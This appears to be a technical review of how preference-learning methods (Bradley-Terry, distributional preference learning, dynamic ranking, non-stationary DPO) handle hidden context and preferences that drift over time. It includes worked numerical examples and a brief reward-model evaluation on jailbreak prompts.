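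They give a counterexample much like the one above. Option A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, B is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and C is always worth 2. The expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. For every pair, most comparisons favor the option with the higher expected utility, but the Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B first.

Expected utility averages the rewards themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count instead replaces each reward with its percentile among the options in that context and then averages the percentiles, so extreme rewards lose most of their extra weight. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the fitted reward ranks that information low, even though a minority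 needs it badly. Expected utility would rank it high. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Bradley-Terry fit does rank options by expected utility if the options' deviations from their average rewards are independent of each other and follow the same distribution, and if small differences between two options' deviations are possible. Daily moods might meet these conditions if they affected each option separately and by similar amounts. A lasting change of taste generally doesn't. In the counterexample, if the contexts are dates, A's reward moves by 10, B's by 2 and C's not at all, so their deviations follow different distributions.

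No other method of analysing comparisons can recover expected utility in general. The proof in *Distributional Preference Learning* needs only two options, $a$ and $b$. In the first case, half the time $b$ is worth 3 more than $a$, and the other half it is worth 1 less. In the second case, half the time $b$ is worth 1 more than $a$, and the other half it is worth 3 less. A person who always picks the better option picks $b$ 50% of the time in both cases, but on average $b$ is worth 1 more than $a$ in the first case and 1 less in the second.

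Ratings avoid this problem but create others. Pukdee and colleagues note that people often find it far easier to compare two answers than to give calibrated scores. If a user's standards rise during the year, her ratings fall even when her preferences stay the same.

### Learning a spread as well as a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single score. One version fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so that

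$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values. The spread represents disagreement between hidden contexts, so it need not vanish as data accumulate. From these distributions one can calculate an $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the visible features explain. A low value suggests that hidden context matters.

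Their synthetic test has options numbered from 0 to 1 and a hidden coin toss. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number. The rest are worth twice their number after heads and nothing after tails. Each option's expected utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 is best. But its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45. The ordinary fit closely followed the Borda count, and the distributional models correctly gave a wide spread to the options above 0.8.

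The larger test used comparisons of chatbot answers that human raters had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The standard was often clear from the user's question, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The reward models were fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. The categorical version's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

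The researchers then applied the models to 187 jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. They also tried scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean, which penalises answers with a wide spread.

| Model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
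|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from avoiding answers on which the two standards conflict. Estimating a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary fit when they used the mean. An ordinary fit on harmlessness data alone preferred the harmful answer only 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

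Real disagreement is harder to detect. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the normal version on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. The detection score was how often a method rated a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. The normal version scored 0.549 and 0.573, while ordinary Bradley-Terry fits to the same individual judgements scored 0.438 and 0.489. But the normal version picked the preferred answer only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% and 68% for the ordinary fits. A variant that also uses ties and the strength of each preference closed this accuracy gap and raised the detection scores to 0.615 and 0.582.

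For a person whose preferences changed, such a model could show which options rose or fell, but not when, because its input still doesn't include the date. In the example with three styles, a categorical model can match all three choice frequencies by giving A a high reward with probability 60% and a low one with probability 40%, and placing B and C in between. Whether A or B then has the higher mean reward depends on where B lies between A's two values, which the comparisons don't determine.

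*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes the related criticism that distributional preference learning averages over the hidden context for each option separately, so it cannot use the fact that the same context affects several of a person's choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses this fact by inferring a hidden variable from several of one annotator's choices and making the reward depend on it. For one person over time, the equivalent would be to infer the variable from choices she made close together in time.

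### From many people to one person at many times

Social-choice theorists usually debate the Borda count as a way to combine many people's preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favours broadly acceptable options over those that a narrow majority loves and a large minority rejects. Critics reply that it favours bland options. If the example described 100 people instead of one person's history, choosing B would spare 40 of them their last choice but give the other 60 their second choice instead of their first.

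This defence fails for a single user whose preferences have changed permanently. No one now ranks A last, so B gives the user her second choice without sparing anyone their last. Someone might argue that her earlier preferences should still count, but that argument would need support from outside voting theory. The defence does hold if her preferences fluctuate and the assistant can't tell which ranking applies today, because B is never worse than her second choice.

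Equal weights are also harder to justify. Counting each person once is a familiar principle of fairness, but no comparable principle supports counting each past choice once, especially when the program decides how often to ask.

The problem with clones carries over fully, because it depends on the options and not on who chooses. Voters can also sometimes gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and this problem carries over in part. If the user notices that the assistant keeps offering B, she can pretend during the later period to like C better than B. The Borda counts then become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A comes first. She could have tried something similar in the earlier period only if she had foreseen the change in her preferences.

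Halpern and colleagues also report worst-case results by Gölz and colleagues on the loss of average welfare. Suppose people choose by a Bradley-Terry model with rationality coefficient $\beta$, and their rewards lie between 0 and 1. For large $\beta$, the best option's average reward can be at least about $\beta$ times the Borda winner's, though the ratio grows no faster than $\beta^2$. With one anonymous comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a ratio much below $\beta/2$, and a rule that sometimes randomises between options guarantees about $\beta/2$. The same calculation applies if we average one person's rewards over dates. But that average includes her past rewards, which matter to a system choosing today only if her old preferences may return.

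Asking each person more than one question can also help. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each type is. The equivalent for a single user is to ask two questions in one sitting and store the answers together. In the example, A would either beat both B and C in a sitting or lose to both, which would reveal the two rankings that can't be seen in the pooled frequencies.

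## Changing preferences mistaken for noisy choices

A user who changes her mind and a user who answers carelessly both produce mixed choices, so in pooled data both seem to have a weak preference. If researchers know the true reward, or fix its scale by convention, they estimate a lower rationality coefficient β for both users, and the change of preference looks like noise.

### How a reversal halves β

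In an invented example, a rater has β = 2 and two answers differ by one unit of reward. She prefers the first answer in 80% of the data and the second in the other 20%, with the same strength. On any given date she picks the answer she prefers 88% of the time. Over the whole record, the probability that she picks the first answer is

$$0.8\times 0.8808 + 0.2\times 0.1192 = 0.7285$$

The logit of this is 0.99, so an analyst who knows the size of the gap would estimate β at about 0.99, half its true value, even though the rater was equally consistent throughout. Even if she always picked the answer she preferred at the time, the first answer would win only 80% of the comparisons and the estimate would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

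A rater who never changed her mind but guessed on 40% of the questions would produce the same data. Half of her guesses would go to the answer she likes less, and

$$0.8\,\sigma + 0.2\,(1-\sigma) = 0.6\,\sigma + 0.4\times\tfrac12$$

holds for a gap of any size. Without dates, no number of comparisons can tell these two raters apart. A rater with a truly low β is slightly different, because her β is the same for every gap. In the example, the apparent β is 1.14 for gaps of half a unit, 0.99 for one unit and 0.66 for two. An analyst who knows the rewards could use this pattern to rule out a constant low β, but not guessing.

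The calibration method of Ghosal and colleagues would give a different result because it measures β using rewards assigned to people. In their user study, seven people gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards in a navigation game. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. This helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult, but mattered less for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Because the reward is fixed during calibration, the resulting β reflects only people's mistakes. If an analyst used β = 2 from such a calibration to fit a rater's own changing preferences, the changes would shrink the fitted reward gap rather than β, giving a gap of 0.49 instead of 1.

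A β that is right for each date is too high for the pooled data. Suppose a program considers only two possible reward gaps between two answers, +1 and −1, which it treats as equally likely at first. If the first answer then wins seven of ten comparisons, the odds in favour of +1 are about 3,000 to 1 with β = 2 and 52 to 1 with β = 0.99. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain.

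A lower β can partly make up for a wrong model of behaviour. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β reduced regret when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. None of the simulated people changed their preferences. When a person's preferences do change, a low β makes the program less confident about everything, including a new preference that all her recent choices support. Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low and less informative when it is high, so a program that mistakes drift for noise may stop asking for demonstrations even though the person could give good ones.

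### Preferences that vary around an average

Preferences may also fluctuate instead of reversing. Suppose the reward gap follows a normal distribution over the dates in the data, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The single gap that the fit approaches is then roughly

$$\Delta^* \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

The logistic curve is close to a cumulative normal curve, $\sigma(x)\approx\Phi(x\sqrt{\pi/8})$, where the factor $\sqrt{\pi/8}$ gives both curves the same slope at zero. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed variation with variance $v$ gives another cumulative normal curve, stretched by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$. Converting back to the logistic curve gives the formula. The fitted gap is 85% of the mean gap when the standard deviation is 1, 62% when it is 2 and 47% when it is 3.

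Economists know this effect from studies in which an influence on people's choices is missing from the data. According to *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006), the argument first appeared in *Specification Error in Probit Models* (Yatchew and Griliches, 1985). A choice model contains a random error with a fixed variance (3.29 in the logistic case). If an omitted influence varies independently of the included ones, its variance $v$ adds to that of the error. The model keeps the error variance at 3.29, so the coefficients shrink by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1+v/3.29}$. Here the omitted influence is whatever changed the preference between dates.

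Cramer tested this on simulated samples of 3,000 choices, repeated 100 times, with an omitted variable of variance 3.29. The remaining coefficient shrank to 0.664 of its true value on average, compared with about 0.70 predicted by his formula and 0.66 by the formula with π/8. When the omitted variable took two values equally often, like a preference that switches halfway through the record, the factor was 0.606. When the split was 20 to 80, it was 0.677. The variance therefore gives a good first estimate of the shrinkage, but the shape of the drift also affects it.

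The shrunken coefficient is still useful for some purposes. Cramer found that leaving out the variable barely changed the other variable's estimated average effect on the choice probability, which was 0.129 either way. For a person whose preferences fluctuate, the shrunken gap correctly predicts how likely she is to pick an answer on a random date from the record, but it understates how strongly she tends to feel on any one date.

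Mistaking changing preferences for noise also makes people hard to compare. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that the scale of fitted utilities is inversely related to the error variance. Two users in a household may have the same average preference, but the one whose preference varies more will get a smaller fitted reward gap between the options. If a program adds up both users' fitted rewards to choose something for the household, that user's preference counts for less.

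### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If drift shrinks every reward gap by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. According to Cramer, omitting variables likewise preserves the relative sizes of the coefficients and the order of cases ranked by predicted probability.

When the rewards of some options vary more than those of others, the fit can reverse their ranking by average reward. Suppose a program compares two writing styles with a common baseline but never with each other. The user's reward for the plain style is always 1.2 above the baseline. Her reward for the humorous style averages 1.5 above it, but this gap has a variance of 9 because on some days she can't stand jokes. The plain style wins 77% of its comparisons and gets a fitted gap of 1.2. The humorous style wins 67% and gets a fitted gap of 0.70 by the approximation, or 0.69 by an exact calculation. The fit therefore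 ranks the plain style first, although the humorous style has the higher average reward.

Comparing the humorous and plain styles directly would not fix this. The user would pick the humorous style about 53% of the time. But if all three pairs came up equally often, the plain style would still have the higher Borda count, 0.62 against 0.60, because the user picks it over the baseline more often than the humorous one.

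A drifting feature weight also shrinks fitted reward gaps unequally, because the variance of a gap grows with the square of the difference in that feature. If the weight on brevity has mean 1 and variance 1, an answer 1 unit shorter than the baseline has a fitted gap of 0.85, but one 3 units shorter has a fitted gap of only 1.41, even though its advantage averages 3. An answer as long as the baseline but with a stable advantage of 1.5 in warmth would therefore rank above the one that is 3 units shorter.

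### What a trained chatbot would do

Developers usually train a chatbot to get a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from a reference policy, which is how the chatbot behaved before this training. The penalty is a weight λ times the KL divergence between the two. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the standard formula for the best policy under this objective:

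$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the developers fix β at 1 for the rater whose preference reverses in 20% of the data. Her reward gap is then 2, but the fitted gap is 0.99. If λ is 0.5 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, a gap of 2 leads to odds of $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, so the chatbot would give the better answer 98% of the time. With a gap of 0.99, the odds are about 7 to 1, and it would do so 88% of the time.

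Whether 98% is the right target depends on when she held the opposite preference. If she held it only at the beginning, the chatbot should give the first answer 98% of the time. If she returns to it unpredictably on one day in five, her average gap is 1.2 and the chatbot should give the first answer 92% of the time. If she switched to it for good near the end of the record, the right target is only 2%. In all three cases, a chatbot using the fitted gap gives the first answer 88% of the time.

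If developers notice that every gap has shrunk equally, they can compensate with a smaller λ, because halving every gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling λ. This doesn't work for unequal shrinkage. In the example with writing styles, with λ = 0.5 and a uniform reference, the average rewards would make the chatbot use the plain style 34% of the time and the humorous one 63%. The fitted rewards make it use them 69% and 25% of the time, and a smaller λ would make it use the plain style even more.

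### Scale, taste and irrationality

If the data contain dates, an analyst can fit the weights separately for each period, but she still won't know what changed. If all the weights halve, the cause may be a lower β, as with a single gap. Suppose instead that a user's fitted weights are 2 on brevity and 1 on warmth in spring, and 1 on each in autumn. A change in β alone can't explain this, because it would have changed both weights in the same proportion. The user may have come to care half as much about brevity while β stayed constant, or twice as much about warmth while β halved.

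Economists have long argued about the same problem in data from many people. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) reports the view that much of the apparent variation in tastes is a pure scale effect, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. It proposes a model in which both scale and taste can vary, and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, reply that no such model can separate the two kinds of variation, a point they credit to Hess and Rose (2012).

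Hess and Train illustrate this with buyers of efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, while people who dislike borrowing may want only rebates. Differences in scale are a third source of correlation between the rebate and loan coefficients. An analyst can estimate only the total correlation from the data, for instance 0.3. The generalised model, in its usual form, has a single parameter for all the correlation, so its "scale" estimate includes correlation from any source. Similarly, if an analyst fitted one fixed set of weights to a person's record and let only β vary over time, changes in the person's preferences would show up as changes in β.

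Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that a person's complete behaviour is compatible with every reward function if the observer must also infer the person's biases. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. In the worst case, a system that acts on its guess about the reward function loses at least half as much reward as the worst possible policy would.

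Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. By this measure, several absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing, and her planner ignores the reward and just lists what she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image in which she wants the exact opposite and always does the worst she can. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra characters of code, so the mirror image is about equally simple.

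These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

If a user chooses brief answers for 300 days and long ones for the next 100, the result implies that at least three explanations fit her behaviour. Her preference may have changed, she may have wanted brief answers throughout and started making mistakes on day 301, or she may always have wanted long answers and chosen wrongly until then. The Bradley-Terry model with a constant positive β selects the first explanation because it assumes that people are more likely to pick what they prefer and are equally reliable at all times. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative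 assumption, which observation alone cannot justify.

The assumption may still be a good one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Asking the user which account is right would provide useful evidence but wouldn't settle the question, because people's judgements of their own values can vary with details as trivial as question order.

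### Recording the rater's state

If choices alone can't separate drift from noise, a program could record other data alongside them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking at the raters' state. They suspect that stressful working conditions, such as long exposure to disturbing material, make raters prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Their model averages choice probabilities over rater states, just as a fixed fit averages them over dates.

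In one illustration, raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points. The pooled probability therefore rises by 3 points. If raters would otherwise be indifferent, it rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. More raters would not remove this shift. The shift is also harder to measure if raters work in groups under shared conditions. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

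Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect that if state effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they will act like label noise and fade as data accumulate. This is right if the effects cancel in the choice probabilities. If they cancel in the rewards instead, the fitted gap remains too small by the factor above, however many labels are collected.

Few datasets record rater states, so the proposal relies on proxies: the share of sensitive prompts a rater has recently seen, the length of a session, and sudden changes in the labels around events such as new instructions. These would help date a change, and an analyst could fit separate rewards for long and short sessions. But a proxy can coincide with other changes, for example if raters get harder questions late in a session. Recording the state also wouldn't show whether strain changed a rater's preferences or how consistently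 the rater applied them, for the reason Hess and Train give.

The proposal is still an untested hypothesis. Testing its main prediction, that the preference for validating answers grows with exposure, requires rater-level data that companies don't publish. The planned pilot study will look for the expected style in the output of three versions of a public language model. It could show that the style is measurable, but not that rater strain caused it.

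### Recording response times

Response times come with an explicit theory. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. The evidence moves faster when the reward gap Δ is larger, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. Code the choice $z$ as +1 or −1, call the response time $t$, and put the thresholds at ½ and −½. Then the choice probabilities are those of the Bradley-Terry model, and the averages satisfy

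$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

The paper argues that binary comparisons reveal only the direction of a preference and that response times add its strength. This is true for a single choice, but over many choices the Bradley-Terry model also estimates strength from how often each option is chosen, as long as the preference is stable. Response times should therefore be most useful when preferences change.

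We can check this on the rater with a gap of +2 in 80% of the data and −2 in the rest. Her average response time is 0.190 in the model's units, because she decides equally fast in both periods. A rater with a constant gap of 0.99 would make the same choices overall but take 0.232 on average. The first rater's choices are too mixed for how fast she makes them, which suggests a reversal. The formula gives a gap of 1.2 on her pooled data, which is exactly her average gap. In general, it gives an average of the gaps weighted by response time, so dates with a weak preference count more.

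This works only if the thresholds are known, so the analyst must calibrate the thresholds instead of β. A rater with thresholds at 0.45 instead of 0.5 decides on less evidence. With a constant gap of 1.09, she would match the first rater in both choice frequency and average response time. To tell them apart, an analyst would need the dates, the full distribution of response times, or a separate measurement of how cautious each rater is.

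The paper's experiments show that response times can help a model adapt to new people. On simulated data, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in its training data, but lowered it from 93% to 91% for people similar to them. The real data came from 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices, accuracy for a new group of people rose from 63% to 71%.

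Neither test involved anyone whose preferences changed. The theory assumes a fixed reward for each type of person and averages the response times of many people of that type on the same question. Applying it to one person whose preferences change would require asking her the same question many times before her preference changes. According to the paper, response times may also be hard to collect. With long chatbot answers, people would probably spend much of the measured time reading.

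Asking two questions in one sitting can reveal separate rankings, and it is also a simpler way to tell drift from noise. The rater whose preference reverses would agree with herself 79% of the time on any one day, but only 60% of the time across two random dates from her record. A rater with a constant gap of 0.99 would agree with herself 60% of the time in both cases. This test can't tell the two raters apart if they remember their first answer and repeat it, so the second question would have to differ enough to prevent this but still have the same reward gap.

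## Pooling all data or weighting recent choices

When a program stores the date of each choice, it can give newer choices more weight than older ones. This recency weighting usually takes one of two forms. A sliding window keeps the latest $w$ choices and drops the rest. Discounting multiplies a choice's weight by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of its age. Both bring the estimate closer to what the person wants today but make it noisier, because they use less data.

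### A reward that moves steadily

The trade-off is easiest to derive from first principles for numerical ratings. Suppose a reward rises by $v$ at every step, and at each step the program gets one rating of it with error variance $s^2$. If the program averages the latest $w$ ratings, these are about $w/2$ steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current reward by $vw/2$. Averaging also reduces the noise variance to $s^2/w$. The mean squared error is the squared lag plus the noise variance:

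$$\frac{v^2w^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$w^* = \left(\frac{2s^2}{v^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With a discount factor, the ratings have an average age of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the noise variance is about $s^2(1-\gamma)/2$. Setting $w = 2/(1-\gamma)$ gives the same error formula as for the window, so the best discount factor has the same error as the best window, to first order.

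In an invented example, $v = 0.001$, $s^2 = 1$ and the record has 1,000 steps, so the reward rises by 1 in total.

| Estimate | Squared lag | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 ratings | 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Latest 63 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Latest 126 (best window) | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Latest 252 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| All 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
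| Discount factor 0.984 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Pooling all the ratings nearly removes the noise, but it estimates the reward as it was 500 steps ago. Using a window of recent ratings matters much more than getting its length exactly right. Halving the best window raises the error by 42% and doubling it raises the error by 67%, so a rough estimate of $v$ is enough to choose the length.

If the reward were known to move in a straight line, the program could estimate it more accurately by fitting a line to all 1,000 ratings and taking the line's end point. The mean squared error would be about $4s^2/n$ for $n$ ratings, or 0.004, a third of the best window's error. But the line would overshoot if the trend had recently stopped. Windows and discounts are more useful when the shape of the drift is unknown.

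A sliding window and a discounted average respond differently to a sudden switch in preferences. In the example, 63 steps after a switch, old ratings make up half of the best window but carry 36% of the weight under the best discount. After 126 steps, the window contains only new ratings, while old ones still carry 13% of the weight in the discounted average.

### A reward that follows a random walk

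Now suppose the reward moves up or down at random, with variance $q$ per step. The latest movement is missing from almost all the ratings in the window, while a movement $w$ steps ago is missing from almost none. Adding up the effects of all these movements gives a lag variance of about $qw/3$, so the mean squared error and the best window are

$$\frac{qw}{3} + \frac{s^2}{w}, \qquad w^* = \sqrt{\frac{3s^2}{q}}$$

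For a discount factor $\gamma$, the mean squared error is about $\frac{q}{2(1-\gamma)} + \frac{s^2(1-\gamma)}{2}$, which is smallest when $1-\gamma = \sqrt{q/s^2}$. With $q = 0.0001$ and $s^2 = 1$, the best discount factor is 0.99, with an error of 0.010. The best window has 173 ratings and an error of 0.0115, which is 15% higher because the window gives its oldest rating the same weight as its newest. Pooling 1,000 ratings gives an error of 0.034.

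The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that moves at random, leads to the same discount. After each new rating $y_T$, it moves the estimate $m$ part of the way towards that rating:

$$m_T = m_{T-1} + K\,(y_T - m_{T-1})$$

If the gain $K$ is constant, a rating that is $k$ steps old has weight $K(1-K)^k$, which is exponential smoothing with $\gamma = 1-K$. For a long random walk with small steps, the filter's gain settles near $\sqrt{q/s^2}$, which matches the best discount found above. When the steps and errors are normally distributed, no other estimate based on past ratings has a smaller mean squared error than the filter's.

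If the filter begins with no information, its first gains are close to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so its estimate is close to a plain average of the ratings so far. In the example, the gain gets close to 0.01 only after 100 to 200 ratings. A program that follows a new user should therefore pool all her ratings at first and discount older ones only once it has enough data.

### From ratings to comparisons

A single choice gives less information about a reward gap than a rating with error variance 1. If the person picks the first option with probability $p$, each choice is roughly as informative as a rating of the gap with error variance $1/(p(1-p))$. That variance is 4 when she is indifferent and 9.5 when the gap is 2 or −2. For a user whose gap falls steadily from +2 to −2 over 400 daily choices, the best window at the end covers about the last 57 choices and gives a typical error of roughly 0.5. The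 pooled fit gives a gap of 0, which is off by 2.

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model extends this to many options by giving each option a score that varies with time. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, estimate the scores at a chosen date by kernel smoothing. They weight each comparison by how close it is to that date, then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted win totals. A bandwidth $h$ controls how quickly the weights fall as comparisons get further from that date.

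Smoothing with weights that never reach zero helps when data are sparse. An ordinary fit to a single date may have no finite solution, but the smoothed fit has one at every date as long as the whole record contains the necessary wins. A window with a sharp edge doesn't guarantee this, because it gives zero weight to the choices outside it.

Bong and colleagues assume that choice probabilities change gradually, with an upper limit on their speed. With $N$ options and at least $T$ comparisons of each pair, their error bound at a fixed date is of order

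$$\left(\frac{\log N}{NT}\right)^{1/3}$$

if every pair comes up equally often. For a Bradley-Terry model with constant scores, the exponent is 1/2. Eight times as much data would therefore halve the error when preferences drift and divide it by 2.8 when they do not. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong at some date, the bound applies to the pseudo-true scores. But the method converges only if the smoothed data compare each option about equally often with all the others.

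This bound covers dates inside the record. Another bound, with a larger logarithmic factor, covers all dates at once, including the end points. Estimating today's preference, at the end of the record, is harder than the rates suggest because only older choices are available. In the middle of a steady trend, the lags of earlier and later choices cancel.

Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, reach the same exponent with simpler smoothing. They average the results from neighbouring dates with equal weights and then apply Rank Centrality. This method scores each option by the share of time a random walk spends there, where the walk moves more often towards winners. If comparisons take place on $T$ evenly spaced dates within a fixed period, the best neighbourhood includes about $T^{2/3}$ dates and the error is of order $T^{-1/3}$. If the probabilities do not change,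 the best neighbourhood includes every date and the error falls to order $T^{-1/2}$.

The derivation for ratings gives the same exponents. If a total change $V$ is spread over $T$ steps, then $v = V/T$, so the best window grows as $T^{2/3}$ and the typical error shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. In both cases, a larger $T$ means denser data about the same change. But if a user makes one choice a day and keeps drifting at the same speed, the data get no denser as the record grows, and the error of the best window stays at a level set by $v$ and $s^2$.

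### Discounting in chatbot training

Son and colleagues bring recency weighting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that under the usual training objective, the best policy reveals the reward. If $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, the implied reward gap between a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $a'$ to a prompt $x$ is

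$$h_\theta = \tau\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \tau\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)}$$

where $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, discounts each comparison by its age. For comparisons made at times $t_i$ before the current time $T$, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\ln\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i,a_i')\big)$$

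With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison 20 steps older than the newest has 36% of the newest one's weight. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

The theory covers log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features determines how likely each answer is. It assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that the weights at each time step are unique. The reference policy must give answers that vary in every feature direction, so that the data contain information about every weight. The number of comparisons at each time step stays between two fixed limits, so the total $n$ grows in proportion to the number of time steps $T$. The total change in the weights stays within a known variation budget $B_T$.

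Under these assumptions, Son and colleagues split the error in the current weights into a learning part, which comes from limited and noisy data, and a tracking part, which comes from drift. With fixed constants collected in $C$ and $C'$, their bound is

$$\underbrace{2\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{C'\,B_T}{T(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}}_{\text{tracking}}$$

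Here $W$ is the upper limit on the size of the weights, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. As in the derivation for ratings, a discount factor closer to 1 increases the tracking part. The learning part does not contain $\gamma$, because the bound measures error on a scale that also discounts old comparisons. The extra noise appears when the proof converts this error into lost reward, because the conversion multiplies both parts by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}$.

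The theorem sets the discount factor to

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

With 100 time steps, 8 features and a budget of 2, this gives 0.95. The regret, meaning the expected reward at time $T$ that the trained policy loses compared with the best one, is then at most of order

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For comparison, Son and colleagues cite a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for standard methods when preferences are stable. To halve the bound, a developer needs 16 times as much data under drift and 4 times as much without it.

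The bound shrinks only if the budget grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. For a single switch, or a trend that eventually stops, the budget is fixed and the bound goes to zero. For a trend that continues at a constant speed, a repeating cycle, or a random walk, the budget grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound eventually exceeds any possible loss.

Even with a fixed budget, the theorem cannot be right as stated, because its assumptions allow the whole change to happen in the last time step. Suppose one user wants brief answers throughout, and another wants them until time $T-1$ and long ones at time $T$. Both produce the same data, so no method can serve both well, yet the bound implies that the loss goes to zero for each. The error is in a step of the proof that replaces one sum over time with another. This replacement is valid if the change is spread evenly over a long record, but the proof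 applies it to changes of any timing. For a change in the last time step, the claimed upper bound is too small by a factor of $T/2$.

The guarantee is more plausible when preferences have been nearly stable for some time before $T$. In a long record with $\gamma = 0.95$, comparisons from before a switch still have 60% of the total weight 10 steps later, but only 5% after 60 steps.

When the change is spread evenly, the recommended discount reduces the weight of old ratings faster than necessary. In the example with 1,000 ratings, putting a budget of 1 and $d = 1$ into the formula gives $\gamma = 0.968$. The mean squared error would be 0.017, slightly more than the 0.012 for the best discount and much less than the 0.25 for pooling.

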